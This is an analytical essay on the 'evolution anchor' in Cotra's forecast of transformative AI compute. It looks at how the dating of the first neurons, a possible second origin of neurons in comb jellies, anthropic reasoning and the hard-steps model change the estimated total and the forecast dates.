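The early rate could perhaps have been close to the later one, because before large animals evolved, tiny ones had fewer predators and competitors and may have taken a larger share of the available food. It is much harder to see how the early rate could have been ten times as high for hundreds of millions of years. A rate well below the later one is more likely, though "a tenth" is only an example and the true fraction could be far smaller.

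### Counting nematodes before there were any

If Cotra's formula started a billion years ago, it would include 1e21 nematodes for at least 240 million years before any could have existed. Nematodes are bilaterians, and even the oldest dates in recent relaxed-clock studies put the last common ancestor of living bilaterians no earlier than about 760 Ma. Carlisle and colleagues date the origin of bilaterians to between 582 and 569 Ma, so on their dates even Cotra's 600 million years would start too early for nematodes.

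Cotra used nematodes to stand for all animals with tiny nervous systems, so the question is whether something else did as much computing before nematodes evolved.

That is doubtful for the earliest animals with neurons. Nematodes thrive in soil and between grains of sea-floor sediment. There was little soil of the modern kind before plants spread over the land, less than 500 million years ago. Microbial mats covered much of the Ediacaran sea floor, and few animals burrowed through it until near the end of that period. The first animals with nerve nets may have floated in the water or sat on the seabed instead. They could have been larger than nematodes, with more neurons each, but there is no good way to estimate how many there were.

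Shulman and Bostrom's count has a similar problem. All the groups they name (insects, copepods, birds, reptiles and mammals) evolved after 540 Ma. Applying their figure of 1e25 neurons to a full billion years therefore counts these animals during the first 46% of that time, before any of them had evolved.

The same objection applies, less strongly, to the period after 540 Ma. If half of the modern rate depends on land animals, and that half appeared 400 million years ago, the total since 540 Ma would fall by 13%. That is a larger change than moving the start date from 540 to 600 Ma at a constant rate. Better data on the history of animal numbers would improve the estimate more than a more exact date for the first neuron.

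### Does a second origin change the total?

If comb jellies branched off first and neurons evolved only once, the first neuron is at least as old as the first split among living animals. If neurons instead evolved twice, the first neuron in human ancestry could be as recent as the split between cnidarians and bilaterians. The time between the two splits roughly indicates how much the number of origins could change the start date.

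The table compares the two splits, using the midpoint of each study's clock-date range and a constant rate of 1e25 FLOP/s. The midpoints are crude because the two dates in a study tend to move together, but they show the size of the effect.

| Timescale | First split among living animals (Ma) | Cnidarians split from bilaterians (Ma) | Totals (FLOP) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budd and Mann | 565 | 555 | 1.78e41 and 1.75e41 | 2% |
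| Carlisle and colleagues | 603 | 580 | 1.90e41 and 1.83e41 | 4% |
| dos Reis and colleagues | 742 | 686 | 2.34e41 and 2.17e41 | 8% |
| Lole Durbin and colleagues | 782 | 718 | 2.47e41 and 2.26e41 | 9% |

The choice of timescale affects the total more than whether neurons evolved once or twice, a question zoologists argue about a great deal. For the first split, the oldest midpoint gives a total 38% higher than the youngest, while the difference between the two splits is never more than 9%. The number of origins matters less because both answers put the origin of neurons in the same stretch of animal history, which on most timescales is short compared with the time since.

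A single origin could still make a larger difference if the first neuron appeared long before living animals began to diverge. For example, starting the count at 900 Ma instead of at Lole Durbin and colleagues' midpoint for the cnidarian–bilaterian split would add 25% to the total. This is an upper-end case, and it assumes a constant rate of computation during a time when there may have been very few animals.

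Comb jellies could also have evolved their own neurons before our ancestors did. In that case, a count of every nervous system should include some years when only comb jellies had neurons. Those years would probably add very little to the total. If comb jellies computed at a hundredth of the modern rate for the 64 million years between the last two midpoints in the table, they would add less than 0.1%.

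### From FLOP to years of delay

A forecaster may care less about the total than about when anyone could afford it. If the amount of computation that developers can afford grows steadily, multiplying the requirement by some ratio delays the date by

delay = log2(ratio) × doubling time.

The logarithm counts how many doublings it takes to cover the difference. A factor of 1.85 is 0.89 doublings.

The relevant doubling time is that of effective computation, which includes better algorithms as well as more hardware. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out Cotra's assumptions from 2025 onwards. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest training run also doubles every 2.5 years at first. Better algorithms halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, and for the evolution anchor Cotra used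 2 years. Growth of this kind adds up in doublings per year:

1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 doublings per year.

Effective computation then doubles every 0.77 years, so starting the count a billion years ago instead of 540 million delays the date by about eight months. If early animals computed at a tenth of the later rate, moving the start from 600 Ma to 1,000 Ma would delay it by about four weeks.

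Other growth rates give similar answers. Hadshar reports forecasts from a 2022 tournament by superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. They expected prices to halve every 4.1 years, spending to double every 8.4 years and algorithms to halve the requirement every 1.6 years. At those rates, the delay is about 11 months. Astral Codex Ten says that forecasters using Cotra's approach expected effective computation to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. The delay is about six months at the first rate and about three months at the second.

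However, the formula assumes steady growth. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that Cotra instead modelled prices, spending and algorithms with curves that rise quickly and then level off. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which she expected to grow by 3% a year. In her model, computation becomes about six orders of magnitude cheaper by 2100, and algorithms improve by at most five.

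| Stage of growth, on Cotra's assumptions | Doubling time (years) | Delay for a factor of 1.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, spending and algorithms all improving quickly | 0.77 | 8 months |
| Spending grows only with GDP | 1.1 | 11 months |
| Algorithms have also levelled off | 2.3 | 2 years |
| Prices have levelled off too | 23 | 21 years |

The last row matters for the evolution anchor because the anchor would still require about 1e36 FLOP after five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress. On Cotra's assumptions, the largest affordable training run reaches that size only in the last decades of the century, when GDP is almost the only factor still growing. So if the evolution anchor were the right guide and its median exactly correct, a factor of 1.85 could delay transformative AI by a decade or two rather than eight months.

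That effect hardly changes Cotra's overall forecast, because she gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10% and spread its probability over many orders of magnitude. The standard deviation is about five orders of magnitude, so no single order of magnitude holds much more than 8% of the anchor's probability. Shifting the anchor by 0.27 orders of magnitude therefore adds or removes at most about two percentage points from the chance that its compute is affordable by any given year. After the 10% weight, the overall forecast changes by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

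Cotra's model gives about an 8% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Between 2030 and 2050 the probability rises by about 1.9 points a year, so a change of 0.2 points shifts the forecast by about six weeks. After 2050 the probability rises more slowly, so the same change shifts the forecast by about four months. By comparison, Hadshar found that replacing Cotra's growth assumptions with the superforecasters' moved the median forecast from 2050 to about 2090.

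## Would a double origin show that neurons are easy to evolve?

If neurons evolved twice, that might seem to show that they evolve easily. Whether they do could matter more to the evolution anchor than the few per cent by which a second origin changes the total. The anchor's total comes from one planet where natural selection eventually produced human intelligence. If most similar planets would also produce it, the total is a fair estimate of the computation engineers would need to copy natural selection. If only one in a million would, they might have to run a million Earths, which would take about a million times as much computation.

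### Why our own history says so little

Shulman and Bostrom explain the difficulty with two scenarios. Human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life in the first, and on one planet in 10^1000 in the second. Intelligent beings in either scenario would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, so we can't infer which scenario is true from the fact that it evolved on ours. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. It applies to everything that intelligence required, including the neurons of our own ancestors.

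Traits that our existence did not require are more informative. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* uses sonar as an example. Humans would be here whether or not bats had evolved sonar, so if it were very hard to evolve, we should expect to live on a planet without it. If someone starts out thinking it equally likely that sonar exists on 1% of inhabited planets or on all of them, finding it on Earth makes "all of them" 100 times as likely as "1%".

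A second origin of neurons would be informative in the same way, because our existence required neurons to evolve in our own ancestors but did not require them to evolve separately in comb jellies. In 2012, two years before Moroz and colleagues published their comb jelly genome, Shulman and Bostrom assumed that nervous systems had evolved only once, and warned that their evolution might therefore have been arbitrarily difficult.

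Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, offer a way to measure how much a repeat would tell us. They assume that an evolutionary change has a constant chance of happening each year, with an average waiting time β. The probability that it happens at least once more during a further period τ is then

1 − e^(−τ/β).

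The table applies this to comb jellies, supposing they had 200 million years in which to evolve neurons.

| Average wait for neurons to evolve | Chance of a second origin within 200 million years |
|---|---|
| 200 million years | 63% |
| 5.5 billion years (about as long as Earth can support life) | 3.6% |
| 1 trillion years | 0.02% |

A proven second origin would favour the shortest of these waits over the longest by a factor of about 3,000. But nobody has proved one, and the present evidence favours two origins over one by only a small factor. That evidence can shift the odds between "easy" and "hard" by no more than the same factor.

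Arguing from a double origin that neurons are easy to evolve is also partly circular, because part of the case for two origins assumes that neurons are about as easy to gain as to lose. Someone who already believes that neurons are almost impossible to evolve should conclude from the animal family tree that they evolved once and that sponges and placozoans lost them.

Even a proven double origin would not show that neurons are inevitable. If sponges and placozoans never had neurons, they have lived without them for more than 500 million years.

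### Does our existence count as evidence?

The argument so far relies on the self-sampling assumption, under which we reason as if we were a random sample from all observers of some kind. If the kind is "intelligent beings that evolved", every one of them comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved on ours is not evidence of how easily it evolves. A second origin of neurons would still be evidence that neurons are easy to evolve.

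Under the self-indication assumption, our existence also favours hypotheses with more observers like us. Someone who initially thought Shulman and Bostrom's two scenarios equally likely would then consider the easy one about 10^1000 times as likely as the other, and the evidence from comb jellies would hardly matter. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues object that the same rule makes an enormous or infinite universe almost certain, whatever astronomers find.

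Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reach a conclusion closer to self-sampling. Suppose there are N planets where life could arise, and each has a probability p of producing observers. On their method, our existence is evidence only that observers arose somewhere, which has the probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With a million planets, this counts heavily against values of p far below one in a million. But it is almost equally likely whether p is one in a thousand or 1, so it can't show that observers are common.

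Whitmire (2025) disagrees in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, which is about the origin of life rather than neurons. Whitmire argues that we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it began, just as we would judge whether a coin that landed heads three times is fair by how probable that result was before the tosses. On that basis, life on Earth favours an easy origin by more than ten to one. But we would have heard about the coin however it landed, whereas nobody would have studied Earth if it had stayed lifeless.

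Whitmire's better example is that your existence is evidence that your parents were not using contraception when they conceived you. That is true because some couples use contraception and others don't, and couples who don't use it have more children. The same reasoning does not apply to the origin of life, because whether life starts easily is a single fact about all Earth-like planets.

### What both lineages inherited

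Even on the self-sampling assumption, a second origin of neurons would tell us about only part of the route to human intelligence. We can write the probability that a planet with life completes the route as a product:

P(parts) × P(neurons, given the parts) × P(human-level intelligence, given neurons).

The "parts" are the vesicles, ion channels and peptide signalling that comb jellies and our own ancestors both inherited. A second origin would therefore be evidence that the middle probability is fairly high, but not about how often the parts evolve. Observers on a planet with the parts would be just as likely to find a second origin if the parts appeared on only one planet in a million as if they appeared on every planet.

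Shulman and Bostrom point out that separately evolved eyes also relied on inherited parts, such as the light-detecting proteins called opsins. They warn that some obscure inherited feature could have been essential to intelligence and have arisen only by extraordinary luck. Both lineages also evolved on Earth, so a second origin can't show whether the planet's chemistry or climate was unusually favourable.

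In Maxmen's *Evolution May Be Drunk, But It's Serious About Making Brains*, the biologist Andreas Hejnol guesses that similar nervous systems are no coincidence, because long cells that signal with chemicals are a good way to communicate quickly. Intelligent aliens might therefore have neurons too. This is a reasonable guess about what alien nervous systems would look like, but we can't infer from it how many planets would have them.

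### From neurons to human intelligence

Comb jellies are also weak evidence about the last probability in the product. Shulman and Bostrom get better evidence from clever animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was probably a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. The lineages of crows and elephants split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, and both later evolved similar abilities. Humans could have existed even if none of these animals had become clever, so getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly capable brain was probably not very hard.

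No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence than it seems that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because humans have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user and may have driven their closest rivals to extinction.

Shulman draws three possible conclusions from the intelligence of animals such as crows and octopuses. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily from a flatworm-like start, or there may be a hard step between these animals and humans. Or the neurons of the common ancestor may have been unusually easy to build on, in which case we find ourselves descended from them because other kinds rarely lead to observers.

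If comb jellies evolved their neurons separately, they offer a small test of this last idea. Their nervous system has had more than 500 million years to improve, and no comb jelly is known to rival an octopus. This is only weak evidence that many kinds of nervous system are dead ends, because jellyfish and corals haven't rivalled the octopus either, and their neurons probably share an origin with ours. The way an animal lives may matter more than the kind of neurons it has.

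Shulman and Bostrom also worry that the first nervous system to evolve might occupy all the available niches and prevent better nervous systems from evolving. A double origin would show that the first nervous system on Earth did not completely prevent another from evolving.

### Neurons in the hard-steps model

Some researchers try to estimate the odds from the timing of evolution. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time humans took to evolve was roughly comparable to the lifetime of the Sun. The two depend on different processes, so there was no obvious reason for them to match. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet has, and that we live on one of the rare planets where it evolved in time.

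In Carter's model, intelligence requires a few "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson, who compared these steps to locks. In his example, people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Among the successes, a lock that normally takes ten hours will have taken about as long as one that normally takes a million years, because both had to open within the hour.

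Hard steps therefore tend to be spread fairly evenly over a planet's habitable time, with a similar gap after the last one. If n hard steps fit into a habitable time T, the average gap is T/(n + 1). Earth has about a billion habitable years left, which suggests a handful of hard steps. If there were seven, only 21% of the planets that complete them all would do so as early as Earth did.

The date of the first neurons can't show whether they were a hard step. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the average gap would be about 920 million years. The gap between the first neurons and humans is somewhat shorter than that whether neurons are 557 or 800 million years old, but neither gap would be surprising.

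The gap between the origin of animals and the first neurons could be more revealing. In this model, the probability that a particular gap is shorter than x is

1 − (1 − x/T)^n.

That is about 5% for a gap of 60 million years and 17% for 200 million years. If neurons followed soon after the first animals, the two were probably not separate hard steps. But nobody knows how long the gap was. The model also assumes that steps are permanent. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall add disasters that can undo a step, which can make hard steps happen faster on planets that succeed.

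A second origin would be better evidence than any date. If the average wait for neurons were as long as Earth's entire habitable time, comb jellies would have had only a 3.6% chance of evolving them in 200 million years. A second origin would therefore make turning the inherited parts into neurons a poor candidate for a hard step. Few people have proposed it as one. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) compiles candidates from eight publications. All eight included the origin of life and of humans, and four included complex animals, but none listed neurons.

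### Are there any hard steps?

In the final version of their paper, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025, Mills and colleagues argue that there may be no hard steps, because a trait that seems to have evolved once need not be improbable. Other lineages may have evolved it and died out. For example, the ancestors of plants acquired their light-harvesting structures from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of them. Alternatively, the first lineage to evolve a trait may have taken the available niches and kept others from evolving it.

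A second origin would show that neurons were not extremely hard to evolve from the inherited parts, but a single origin would leave open whether they were.

Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to changes in the environment. Humans need at least half of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere did not reliably reach until about 400 million years ago. Animals in general need much less, but they too could not evolve until some oxygen was available. Once a barrier like this is gone, several lineages that already have the necessary parts might evolve the same trait at about the same time. A double origin of neurons would fit that pattern but would not show that oxygen was the barrier.

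Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias that any one of the steps might have waited for the right conditions, but that without hard steps it would be a remarkable coincidence for the gaps between the steps to be similar to one another and to the time Earth has left. Hanson also thinks the absence of visible aliens means that something on the route to a spacefaring civilisation must be very improbable, whether it is behind us or still ahead.

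The even spacing is less impressive than Hanson suggests. The five candidates that Mills and colleagues examined are 840 million years apart on average, but the longest gaps are two to three times the shortest. They are also the most popular choices from a long list of possible milestones, and a different selection could be less evenly spaced. Hanson's point about aliens is harder to answer, but it concerns the whole evolutionary route and gives no reason to single out neurons as a hard step.

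Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested the effect of late oxygen by assuming that two of the steps became possible only after oxygen rose. Their model still put more than 60% of the probability on rates so low that intelligence has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. But that result depends heavily on their starting assumptions, which allowed average waits of up to 1e19 years. They acknowledge that the timing of the steps can't distinguish a long wait from an extremely long one. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and suggest testing it by looking for signs of life in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets.

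### One lucky run or a typical one?

Much of this uncertainty does not affect the evolution anchor's total, because the count starts with the first nerve nets. It excludes the origins of life, of complex cells and of the parts of neurons. Engineers who start with working artificial neurons would not have to repeat those steps, however unlikely they were.

The expected compute depends on the fraction of runs, starting from simple nervous systems, that would reach human-level intelligence. If that fraction is p, engineers would need about 1/p runs on average. At Cotra's rate, one run covering the time since 600 Ma takes 1.9e41 FLOP. If half of all runs succeeded, the expected total would be about 3.8e41 FLOP, and if one in a thousand did, it would be about 1.9e44 FLOP.

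A double origin would barely help us estimate p. It would somewhat reduce the chance that real neurons depend on a rare trick that artificial ones lack, unless the trick lies in the parts that both lineages inherited. Octopuses and crows are better evidence, and they suggest that a typical run of evolution would get at least as far as clever animals. We have no similar evidence about getting from clever animals to human intelligence. The anchor's total is therefore the computation used by one successful run, and it is a reliable upper bound only if that last step did not take much luck.
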